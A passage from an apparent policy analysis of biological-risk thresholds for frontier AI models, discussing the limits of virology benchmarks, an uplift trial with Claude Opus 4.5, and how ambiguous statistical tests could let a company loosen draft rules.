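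No committee could fill in the details with confidence yet. Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can set a sound minimum threshold for biology, even though the companies' wording at the lower level is already similar. No existing test is at once hard enough for the best models, accepted across the field and broad enough to cover the whole process of making a weapon. Serious attacks are also so rare that researchers have almost no record to check their estimates against. Leading models score about 52% on one virology test, compared with about 22% for experts, so the third clause would send every leading model to the trial. But the score is weak evidence of whether a beginner could do the practical work.

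The trial also has problems. Only Anthropic has run anything close to it, and the reported results have no confidence intervals. Help from Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied participants' scores by 1.97, just under the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. A model with that result would pass if the clause applied only to the best estimate, but would almost certainly fail if the whole confidence interval had to lie below 2. The drafts above do not specify which test applies, so a reluctant company could weaken either draft considerably by choosing the more lenient test, without changing the list of risks or the headline limit.
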